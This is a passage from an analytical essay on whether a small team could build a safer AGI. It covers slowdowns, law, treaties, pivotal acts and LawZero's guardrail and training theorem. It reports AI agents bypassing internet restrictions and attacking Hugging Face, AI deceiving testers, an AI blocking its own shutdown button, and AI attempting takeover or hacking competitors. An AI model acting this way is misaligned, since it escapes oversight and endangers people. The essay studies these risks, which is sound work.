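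Amodei's theory did better than Yudkowsky's assumption on the narrow question of whether the field would come to take the danger seriously. It isn't a clean test, because Amodei went on to run one of the companies whose behaviour decided the matter. The change also came partly from something Yudkowsky had said would give him hope. The July attack on Hugging Face and several smaller incidents gave people concrete examples of the danger, and Amodei cited them.

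The companies responded more modestly. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July attack, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Later that month it paused training of its most capable models again, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next flagship model's pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January.

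Amodei said that Anthropic delayed training a stronger model because it wanted better safeguards first, not because of a safety incident. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than a hundred others to follow, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. He announced the delay eleven days after the company's shares began trading, when investors had reason to dislike it. The delay is at least six weeks long, but smaller research runs continued through it, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

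None of this binds anyone. The page that the six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September looks the most binding, and Trump called it "morally binding". It calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities, have an internal team check its work, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile newsletter article, points out that the document has 308 words and no deadlines, penalties or means of enforcement, and that the signatories already had all four measures in place.

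Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement could lead to limits on AI development, but it does not contain any.

Karnofsky's prediction about governments has been less accurate than Amodei's prediction about the field. Politicians have listened more than Yudkowsky expected, but Trump has rejected a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China.

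### Getting the leading developers to change design

If every leading developer switched to a safer architecture, the need to build one first would almost disappear. There is little sign of such a switch so far. Amodei proposes using the extra time for alignment, interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), security and testing, all of which are ways of making the present kind of system safer.

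Switching would also be expensive. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a nightmare in which the field was full of mature, powerful techniques that couldn't be used to build a Friendly AI without redoing three decades of work. Even if today's techniques are like that, developers who have spent tens of billions of dollars on one design will want a lot of evidence before they give it up.

They also need a safer design to switch to. Somebody has to develop it far enough to show that it works, which is a large part of what the thirty engineers propose to do. But if the leading developers can be persuaded to switch, the engineers don't have to finish first. A convincing smaller system might be enough, and a donor could pay for that without betting that the engineers would finish before everyone else.

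### Slowing down together

A coordinated slowdown would give people more time to repair the existing design. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially, if developers use it for alignment. That would remove much of the need to build a safer architecture first if engineers can patch the flaws, but very little if the design is unfixable in Byrnes's sense and the safer path takes ten years.

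The people who want the ability to slow down don't agree on how to use it. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July statement although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to design the mechanisms before the government steps in.

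Antitrust law is an obstacle to AI companies agreeing to slow down. Such an agreement can look very much like competitors agreeing to restrict output, which the Sherman Act forbids. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, finds that existing protections for joint research only partly cover these agreements, and that companies may need the government's involvement or a new exemption from Congress. For now, only voluntary promises support a slowdown.

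The precedents are mixed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which did much to keep early work on new DNA techniques from getting ahead of what scientists knew about the risks. It also cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing looks like the closer comparison because AI companies are competing for a market, while the scientists at Asilomar were mostly competing for discoveries.

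### Making it law

Amodei now argues that voluntary measures are not enough. In his November essay he proposed that US law require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous.

Whether a safer architecture needs to be built first depends most on whether the rules cover training and internal use. A rule that restricts only sales would not prevent an AGI from doing damage from inside the laboratory. OpenAI used the model responsible for most of the July attack only for research, so a ban on its release would have made no difference.

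Critics suspect the companies' motives. AI Central argues that the large laboratories are writing rules they already satisfy, while smaller competitors would bear the full cost of compliance. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has said something similar. Even if the critics are wrong about the motives, the thirty engineers should worry about the effect. A small team with an unusual design would need auditors, an internal verification team and a board committee before it had a product. A law of this kind could make the project both less necessary and harder to carry out.

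A national law also covers developers in only one country. An American law would remove most of the need to build the safer architecture first if American companies were so far ahead that nobody else could build AGI for many years, but much less of it if foreign developers were close behind.

### A treaty, or declining to race

Anthropic holds that a credible slowdown needs an international agreement whose members can check each other's compliance. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), a Greek news report on the July statement, people would have to decide what development triggers the slowdown, who certifies compliance and when the restrictions end. Checking compliance is the hardest part, because companies can train models with computing resources that are difficult to monitor from abroad.

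Tegmark thinks governments can start without a treaty. He was writing against the "entente" strategy Amodei favoured in 2024, in which democracies would scale up AI quickly to gain an advantage over their adversaries. Tegmark objects that this treats a suicide race as if it were an arms race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. He believes the race to AGI is a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. His argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, as long as it arrives before people can control it.

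If Tegmark is right, a government has a selfish reason to keep its own companies from building something that would destroy it, even if it doesn't trust its rival. He proposes that each country set safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aeroplanes, and go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. AGI would have to wait until its developers could offer numerical guarantees like those required for jet engines, which must fail less than once in a million hours, and nuclear reactors, which must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year. Once the US and China had each adopted such standards, both would want other countries to do the same and could jointly press them to do so.

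A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* replied that the winning move is agreement, which is quite different from not playing. I think the commenter has found the weak point in Tegmark's plan, which works without a treaty only if both governments expect to lose control of AGI. A government that expects this will hold back on its own, but one that expects to keep control sees an ordinary arms race and gains if its rival holds back. Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown suggests that his government expects to keep control.

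Another commenter thought the real disagreement was over which is worse or more likely, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule much more might accept a race that Tegmark would refuse.

Tegmark's argument also applies to the engineers, who also propose to race. They would answer that their AGI is the one that people could control. He challenges anyone who thinks they know how to control AGI to publish their plan, and he would apply safety standards to developing potentially uncontrollable AGI as well as to using it. The engineers could then build their system only after showing that it was safe, and he is willing to wait a couple of decades for that.

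A treaty that held would remove the need to build a safer AGI first for as long as it lasted. But it would have to restrain everyone able to build AGI, which makes it nearly unanimous in Yudkowsky's sense. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Their proposal has the same difficulty, and Yudkowsky's point about limited AIs applies to it. The limits protect people only if nobody exceeds them or if the systems that obey them can stop the ones that don't.

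### Adding up the alternatives

The third condition holds only if all four of these remedies fail. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all four failed would be about 41 per cent. It would then be hard to justify being confident that only the project could help.

But the chances are not independent, because competition between companies and between the US and China hinders all four remedies. If competition alone determined whether they failed, they would all fail together, and the chance of that would be 80 per cent, a number used here only for illustration. If each remedy's chance of failure is about right, the true figure lies between 80 per cent and the figure for independent chances, and it falls if one remedy makes another easier. For instance, a law exempting safety agreements from antitrust rules would make a slowdown easier, and a slowdown would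 give diplomats more time to negotiate a treaty.

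## What the project would have to solve beyond its breakthroughs

Suppose the thirty engineers can state a goal that people would want an AGI to have, and their system learns it in small experiments. These would be real breakthroughs, but the engineers would still be a long way from a safe AGI. Yudkowsky estimated in 2013 that finding the rule by which a system works out what to value is only 10 per cent of the work. Later in the conversation that MIRI transcribed, he described the other 90 per cent as building the AI "to an unusually rigorous standard".

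He did not derive these figures, and other people could check them only by doing the work. But if he is roughly right, a donor who reads a proposal full of new ideas about goals learns about only the smaller part of the work. The engineers also can't count on a near miss being a partial success. Muehlhauser gave the example of an AI that gets every human value right except consciousness, and he thought the result would have none of the value of a good future, rather than 99 per cent of it.

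The conversation and Yudkowsky's later writing suggest six requirements that a project would have to meet:

1. The parts form one system that stays safe.
2. The evidence of safety holds outside the test conditions.
3. The system can do enough to matter.
4. Dangerous results stay inside the project.
5. The organisation can halt its own work.
6. Something stops other people from building an unsafe AGI later.

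### Assembling the parts

A safety measure that works alone can fail when combined with another. Amodei thought developers would catch an AI hidden in the plans for a malaria cure by asking the system to predict the future with and without the suspicious component. Yudkowsky agreed that this could work, unless someone else had limited the system to looking a year ahead as a separate precaution. The two predictions might not differ within that year, in which case comparing them would not reveal the hidden AI. He expected conflicts like this because everyone proposes different precautions, and they contradict each other.

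Amodei also suggested keeping the system's stored memory as small as possible, to leave it less room to manipulate people over many exchanges. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine an AI that designs an aeroplane's wing, loses its memory, and then designs the rest of the plane to fit the wing. If it can do that, losing its memory hasn't changed much, and whatever led it to manipulate people the first time will lead it to do so again.

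Both replies relied on a more general argument that a powerful system, whatever its ultimate goal, has reasons to acquire resources, mislead people who might interfere, and avoid shutdown. Yudkowsky compared blocking these tendencies one at a time to playing whack-a-mole with a hundred moles. He thought developers would fail unless they got the system's values right or found a general solution to all of these tendencies at once.

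MIRI's 2017 strategy describes fairly exactly what success would look like. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted it in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). Developers should be able to explain which problem each part of the system solves and why the parts are safe in combination, and they should make only changes that preserve this ability. A team has failed if its system does things that no part would do alone. OpenAI's agents did something like this when they turned a service for installing software into a message board.

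### Evidence that holds outside the test

Tests of a weak system and the behaviour of a much stronger one come from different distributions, so the engineers would need something better than a long record of successful tests. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted a mature theory that would show developers how much they gain from human checks at each stage. They would let the system act on its own only when a well-defined calculation showed that further supervision would make things worse. No developer has anything like that calculation for today's systems.

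Muehlhauser compared the work to sending a robot to Mars. Engineers test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of the system, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause a fault. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because a Mars rover works in an extremely restricted environment with little in it, while an AGI would have to deal with people and everything they have built. Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI would need a lot more work than a rover.

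Engineers who build such machines usually start from a written specification of what the machine must do and under what conditions. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* is by a physicist whose colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The author thinks the safety researchers who have been working towards such specifications for AGI since 2022 are wasting their time. But without a specification, it is hard to see how the thirty engineers, or LawZero, could write a convincing safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

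Yudkowsky's standard for safety is lower than his talk of proofs suggests. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay hosted by MIRI, he says he would accept an AGI that could do the one task that mattered with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks a team that got that far could probably get the risk below 5 per cent with slightly more effort. In his view, nearly all of the difficulty is in bringing the risk of extinction down from near certainty.

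He also thinks that many problems will appear late. One of them is that a system may behave well in order to deceive its testers. If developers know nothing else about the order in which problems arise, he suggests guessing that this one falls in the middle, which would mean that about half of the problems first appear after the deception has begun. There is some reason to hope for earlier warnings. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI that expects its developers to shut it down may attempt a takeover with poor odds, because waiting would mean certain defeat. Such an attempt would reveal the problem while people could still stop the system. A less dramatic sign of failure would be a fault that a patch seemed to have removed but that returns when the system gets smarter.

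### Enough capability to matter

A team can always make its system safer by making it less useful. Yudkowsky writes that a sponge does nothing dangerous, but building one won't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. MIRI's 2017 strategy therefore called for a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning one with just enough ability to end the period of acute danger. Bensinger warned against reading this as "minimally aligned AGI", since alignment would still be the team's top priority.

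Giving the system one limited task might not make it easier to align. Vanessa Kosoy, another safety researcher, considered the task of putting a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. Almost all the difficulty lies in deciding which side effects are undesirable. She thought that what a given agent wants might have a shorter mathematical description than this task, so an AI that worked out what people want could be easier to build. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows what such a description would be for humans, and that people can't reliably teach it to a dangerously intelligent system because the system could fool them.

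An AI with no goals of its own would avoid some of these problems, but it might be much harder to build. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought a goal-free question-answering system was perhaps possible but would take 50 years longer than a Friendly AI. He expected people to need an AI's help in designing AGI, and he couldn't see how a system without goals could have design goals. Amodei and Steinhardt answered that compilers and proof assistants already helped programmers. These examples show that goal-free tools can help, but not that they could help enough with designing AGI.

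If the engineers fail this requirement, their system may pass every safety test, but other developers may ignore it because it can't do what their own systems can. How capable it needs to be depends on what the engineers expect it to do about those developers.

### Keeping dangerous results from leaking

Yudkowsky repeated his 10/90 estimate during a discussion of secrecy. Muehlhauser had just explained that much of MIRI's disagreement with its guests was about whether researchers could tackle most of the AI problem in public. Knowledge of how to build a Friendly AI can also help someone build an unfriendly AGI, and he expected somebody to use it that way. If 90 per cent of the work goes into building a powerful AI that functions properly, most of what the engineers learn could help a careless rival.

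The rival may not want all of the project's results, since a laboratory in a hurry has little use for methods that make building slower and more rigorous. But the engineers would have to decide, for each result, whether it would mainly help people make an AI safe or mainly help them build one. They would also have to keep hackers from stealing the second kind of result and departing colleagues from passing on what they remembered.

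Secrecy would deprive the engineers of help, because the large academic field that Karnofsky wanted would be hard to build without publishing. It would also be hard to know whether the secrecy had worked. If another laboratory announced a system built on the same idea, the engineers might not be able to tell whether the idea had leaked or the laboratory had thought of it independently.

### An organisation that can halt its own work

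MIRI called a project "operationally adequate" if it had strong security, kept its research closed, had trustworthy command and was committed to the common good. It also needed enough resources, a heavy emphasis on alignment, and a security mindset, roughly the habit of looking for ways one's own design could fail. In 2017, MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions.

For trustworthy command, the thirty engineers would need someone who can stop the work, hears about danger in time, and is willing to act on it. Any of these can fail separately. At OpenAI, some staff saw the message board weeks before the security team understood what it meant. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused or delayed some of their training, so large organisations can stop for a while. A small project might find this harder, because it has no other products to earn money during a pause, and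 its donors may have funded it because they feared that someone else would finish first.

The engineers would also need people who try to break the design. Yudkowsky complained that people invented theories of Friendly AI without attacking them as computer security experts attack their own algorithms. He had gone through about ten failed ideas himself before the 2001 design, which he later rejected too. Karnofsky suspected that people were careless because they didn't take the subject seriously. He added that a field can be good at criticism even when its individual members aren't. A secret project would lose much of that outside criticism, so it would have to assign some of its own staff to attack the design and give them the authority to delay a launch.

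To halt its work, the project would also need a system that it can shut down. After Yudkowsky rejected Steinhardt's earlier suggestion of a rule built into the machine, Steinhardt proposed an AI that pursues its goal as well as it can while always keeping a working shutdown button. Yudkowsky objected that the AI would keep the button but put a hand in front of it when someone tried to press it, and Steinhardt agreed. The full problem is even harder because people would want the AI to protect itself from an incoming meteorite but not from a programmer.

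Outsiders could look for signs of failure here before any AGI existed, such as the project carrying on past a danger threshold it had set for itself, or its internal critics starting to leave.

### Stopping the next unsafe AGI

Even if the engineers met all five requirements and built a safe AGI, other people could still build an unsafe one. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful developers hold back, they only delay the danger unless hardware and software stop improving everywhere.

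Yudkowsky was even gloomier in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He said that a handful of coordinated projects could do nothing to prevent somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later, and he thought a handful of major governments couldn't either unless they were willing to start nuclear wars. He also said that some of the leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he worried about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond people like them.

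Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that in many scenarios, good AGIs would fail to defend everyone against bad ones.

Attack may be easier than defence. Someone who releases an engineered virus may need to succeed only once, while defenders have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people. Byrnes lists other advantages of an out-of-control AGI in his introductory series on AGI safety, in a passage Max Ra quoted in a comment. It can steal resources, spread lies, and cause wars or pandemics, and it doesn't have to get different groups of people to agree on a plan.

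Byrnes also expects people to distrust good AGIs. They might be right to, since a deceptive AGI could look just like a trustworthy one. But a defender that nobody trusts won't get control of the power grid or permission to search other people's computers. The defender also has limited resources, and defending the world may mean preventing bad AGIs from existing, which is far more intrusive than repelling an attack.

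Legal limits make this worse. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that does what its owners intend would have to obey the law, because its owners would be liable if it didn't. The law might therefore forbid a good AI from stopping a bad one.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems, which leaves him with three extreme options. Somebody could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. People could rely on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning they don't let people correct them or switch them off. Or, after a first AGI catastrophe, people could build an enormous defence system against all AGIs. He considers all three unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use an AGI aggressively and partly because an imperfect attempt could be disastrous. Under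 the second option, people would also lose the ability to switch the AGIs off, which every repair in July 2026 depended on.

Byrnes's case is weaker if defenders can usually keep up with attackers. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that this is a crux in the debate over whether people could defend themselves against a misaligned AGI. If Tabarrok is right, and his claim also holds for technologies that an AGI invents, Byrnes's first reason is much weaker. The problems of trust, resources and legal authority would remain.

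### Adoption and law

The gentlest route is for other developers to adopt the safer design, which they might do willingly if it were about as capable and cheap as their own. But the engineers would have to share the design, including some results they had kept secret, and a few developers might still refuse. If each of twenty developers had an independent 95 per cent chance of switching (both numbers are invented), the chance that all of them switched would be about 36 per cent. Wide but incomplete adoption is enough only if the safe majority can protect people from the remaining few, a hope Byrnes argues against. The route would also fail if developers copied what made the system capable but left out what made it safe.

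Laws could stop some of the developers who refuse to adopt a safer design. Without a safer alternative, a ban on dangerous AGI would require a country to give up AGI altogether, at least for a time. If there were one, legislators could ban the dangerous design and let companies build the safer one. That would partly answer Trump's objection that a slowdown would lose ground to China. The answer would be weaker if the safety tax were large, meaning that a safe design took much more time or money than an unsafe one, or performed much worse. A ban that made every American system slower would be much like the slowdown he objects to.

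Enforcement depends on what it takes to build an AGI. If it takes an enormous data centre, inspectors know where to look. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* revisits an older scenario in which a small team takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. If that is possible, a law that covers only large data centres would miss the dangerous projects. Unlike the other routes, though, law could give a defensive AGI permission to act.

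### Forceful prevention

The most drastic route is a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AGI that burns all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the action would need to be. He argues that no AGI weak enough to be harmless could carry out a pivotal act, because if one could, people could probably do it already without AGI. The AGI would therefore have to be capable of killing everyone, and its design would have to keep it from doing so, much as a nuclear reactor needs constant control to avoid a meltdown.

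In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objected to planning for the first laboratory with a safe AGI to shut down all the others by force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought the laboratory should use its AGI this way. It might hack competitors, destroy their hardware with tiny robots, run mass media campaigns against them, or make threats.

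Some of the harm would come long before anyone had an AGI. The project would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions wouldn't want to work with them, and as the team grew, its members would start to suspect each other of disloyalty. Departing staff would tell competitors about the plan, and the competitors would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would take more risks to finish first. If the project got a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

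Critch also found a gap in the argument for force. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI, but this doesn't mean the first laboratory has to stop them itself. On the way to AGI, it would probably develop surprising abilities that it could demonstrate to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. He was in favour of humanity having some way to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he didn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build it.

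Several readers thought Critch had mistaken pessimism for bad logic. One agreed with him that advocating force is harmful, but replied that people who favour pivotal acts expect other institutions not to care, and that there is little point in leaving a job to the United Nations if nobody can persuade it to act. Another suggested that most of these people would admit their plan was unlikely to succeed but thought regulation was even less likely to.

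Another reader questioned the premise that Critch shared with his opponents, suggesting that the leading project could perhaps leave the others alone and use its AGI to make people harder to hurt, for example by deploying vaccines. It could also deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people. If its products sold well, it might peacefully extend its lead. The same reader later saw a serious weakness in this idea, because safety measures might slow the project enough for less cautious ones to overtake it.

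Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many states and companies share the work. One company might design the emergency pulse emitters, for instance, while others installed them in different countries. He thought this would be safer because it could happen piece by piece and wouldn't make everyone afraid of one laboratory. Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how those operators would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused.

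Other readers disagreed about whether an AI could disable such a system. One who knew hardware attacks in detail argued that engineers can make some machines practically impossible to hack by giving them fixed code and very few inputs. Another replied that a system for detecting rogue AI would need many inputs and frequent updates, so it would probably be open to attack.

Critch's objections to holding the intention are strong, because most of the damage he describes would occur even if the project never built an AGI. His alternative has weaker support. The July 2026 attack, though an accident, had some of the effect on outsiders that he expected from demonstrations, but governments have so far responded mainly with voluntary agreements and talks. Seth Herd, in a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, concludes that nonproliferation and a benevolent takeover are probably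 the only viable long-term strategies. If he is right, adoption alone won't be enough, and anyone who rejects a takeover has to make some kind of enforceable law work.

For a donor, law backed by a working alternative looks like the best of the three routes. The engineers' AGI wouldn't have to overpower anyone, and a government would have a practical reason to ban the dangerous design. But this route works only if the safety tax is small and AGI is hard to build in secret, and the engineers can control only the size of the tax.

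### The chance of meeting all six

If the six requirements were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.7^6, or about 12 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 53 per cent. The 70 and 90 per cent figures are only illustrations, and the people who drew up MIRI's strategy would probably find them generous. In 2022 Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky and Soares considered their own past alignment research a failure and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves.

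A very good team is more likely to meet every requirement, so the requirements are not independent, and this can matter as much as the chance of meeting each one. Suppose the engineers are equally likely to be excellent, with a 95 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, or mediocre, with a 45 per cent chance. The overall chance of meeting each requirement is still 70 per cent, but the chance of meeting all six is about 37 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent if the requirements were independent. Almost all of that 37 per cent comes from the case in which the team is excellent. A donor who doesn't know which kind of team it is should put considerable effort into finding out.

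Some of the requirements also conflict with each other. Secrecy keeps dangerous results from spreading but also keeps away critics who might find a flaw. A more capable system is more useful but harder to test. A plan to use force requires a more dangerous AGI and, if Critch is right, damages the organisation that has to control it. Such conflicts can make the chance of meeting every requirement lower than it would be if the requirements were independent. If each of the six has a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chances of failure add up to 60 per cent, so the chance of meeting them all could be as low as 40 per cent if no two failures occurred together, or as high as 90 per cent if they always did. If each has a 70 per cent chance, the range is zero to 70 per cent.

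Long lists of requirements can also make people too pessimistic. Each probability being multiplied should assume that the team has already met the earlier requirements, and if a team has met five, we have good reason to think it more likely to meet the sixth. Splitting one requirement into three and giving each part a 70 per cent chance would lower the overall estimate without adding any information about the project.

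A single breakthrough would raise the project's chance of success only modestly. If each of the six requirements had an independent 70 per cent chance of being met, the engineers would have about a 12 per cent chance of meeting them all. If their best idea made the first requirement certain, that chance would rise to about 17 per cent.

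## What existing projects propose and how far they have got

LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is the best-documented safe-architecture project. It has a detailed theory and a large commitment of public money, but it has published hardly any experiments, and none with a trained system of its own design.

LawZero calls that design Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a non-agentic system that explains what it observes and answers questions with a probability attached. The paper suggested it could help scientists do research, act as a guardrail that checks what AI agents propose to do, and later help people build superintelligent AI more safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out the training method and the argument for its safety.

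### Learning from claims without adopting them

LawZero would convert human writing before training on it, to keep its system from picking up human goals. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. LawZero's data would instead contain a true record that the society made this false claim in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of executed programs, and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts.

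One component, the Explainer, then generates hidden statements that could account for a record. If somebody has claimed X, these statements must include "X is true". Another component, the Predictor, estimates how likely each statement is. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and data. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers approximate that target and don't depend on what the answers will bring about, though an honest predictor can still be wrong.

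Suppose a drug has a 50 per cent chance of working, and three researchers independently report that it does. Each would report this with 80 per cent probability if it worked and 20 per cent if it didn't. The chance that it works is now about 98 per cent. If the second and third merely copied the first, the chance is only 80 per cent. The records therefore keep the source and date of each claim to help the system judge how much weight to give it.

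LawZero has specified what the conversion must achieve but has not published a finished method. Outside mathematics and science, almost all the data will be claims, so the system will rarely see directly whether a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be the better explanations because one fact can account for many claims by different people. That seems reasonable for most of chemistry, but less so where nearly everyone repeats the same mistake, since "people believe X" then explains the records about as well as "X is true". They present the assumption as one to test, for instance by asking a trained system pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about what is true or what somebody said.

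### Keeping consequences out of training

Suppose a developer publishes forecasts from different versions of a system and keeps the version with the best record. A published forecast that a bank will collapse can cause a bank run that makes it collapse. The developer would then be unintentionally rewarding versions that make self-fulfilling forecasts.

LawZero's remedy is a rule it calls consequence invariance. Training may use only a fixed set of records and the system's starting assumptions. Developers can't reward, penalise or select a version because of what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers can add observed consequences to the data for a new training run as ordinary evidence, but they can't choose the next version by how well earlier versions' answers worked out. An organisation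 with customers will find this rule demanding, because its customers will want whichever version served them best.

The rule has a mathematical form. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely under the starting assumptions, training must treat a predictor the same as its counterpart with those futures swapped. In the paper's example, a number takes random steps to the left or right, and each published forecast changes the odds of the next step. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +10 from both sides, because it must pull equally hard towards −10 on one side as it does towards +10 on the other. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and have yet to work out exactly how the mathematical condition relates to the plain rule about rewards.

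Some forecasts have more than one right answer. If customers stay calm when the published chance of a bank run is low and panic when it is high, either 5 per cent or 95 per cent might prove correct if published. LawZero uses separate code to choose between such forecasts, following written rules that people can inspect. The rules could favour the forecast that leads to less harm.

### Actions and the guardrail

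This separate code, the scaffold, also handles everything else that resembles acting, such as running searches or calling other programs. Before releasing an answer, it queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise that probability by more than a set threshold. Developers could apply the same check to an ordinary AI agent's proposed actions.

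The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. Raising a risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds about 0.69 on this scale. Raising it from 50 to 50.1 per cent adds only 0.004, though the extra chance of harm is the same. A threshold of 0.1 would block the first release and allow the second, so the guardrail would be much less sensitive when the situation was already dangerous.

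Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 releases each added 0.05 to the log-odds of the same harm, a risk of 0.1 per cent would grow to about 13 per cent, even though every release had passed its own check. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the whole series of releases to stay below a separate limit. A developer must verify or assume that it does for each use. Their approach also requires that withholding an answer be the safe choice. That is usually true for a question about chemistry, but an AI that manages a power grid may do harm by stopping.

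Someone must also define what counts as harm. The authors write that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect one is enough, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. But an agent constrained by the guardrail might well exploit the imperfections.

### What the theorem proves

Training starts from a network with random settings and gradually improves it. The theorem limits the chance that this produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm beyond an acceptable level. It sorts all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the Bayesian target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within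 a band. At every step of training:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof takes only a few lines. If the share is at most C × R in each band, the average over the bands can't exceed C × R. If R is one dangerous predictor in a trillion, the limit is one in a billion when C is a thousand and one in ten when C is a hundred billion. The result is reassuring only if C and R are both small enough, and nobody can compute either directly.

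Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one example, the system screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm occurs only if it wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They call the 1 per cent illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors often share a cause. A predictor that underestimated slow manipulation in general could make all 10,000 errors because of that one fault. If one predictor in a hundred had the fault, R could be near 1 per cent.

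The argument for a small C is that training never rewards danger. Training routinely finds networks much rarer than one in a trillion, since almost no random network predicts anything well, but it finds them by rewarding accuracy. It should therefore favour dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones only by accident. This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a system that developers reward for results, but it doesn't show how large C is.

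One proposal is to look for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. If researchers found many, R would be too large for the argument to work, but if they found none, they might not have looked hard enough. Random sampling won't help much with the most accurate bands because random networks almost never fall in them.

A simpler result doesn't require C to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian target, and it is then safe if the target would be safe behind the guardrail. This result applies only at the end of an idealised training process, and the target could still miss a danger that the data don't reveal.

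Neither result covers deliberate misuse, hostile questions, several predictors interacting, or agents that developers build on top. They also don't fully settle whether the system could hold knowledge that it can't or doesn't express. The Explainer has to state its reasons in sentences, and training penalises inconsistent reasons, but Bengio and colleagues accept that the network's parameters might still encode such knowledge. Of the six requirements for a project, the theorem mostly addresses the need for evidence that holds outside the test conditions, and it meets that requirement only if its assumptions are true.

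LawZero (2026) acknowledged most of these limits when it announced the paper, but also claimed there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, a system that is both accurate and safe might cost far more than one that is only accurate.

### Experiments

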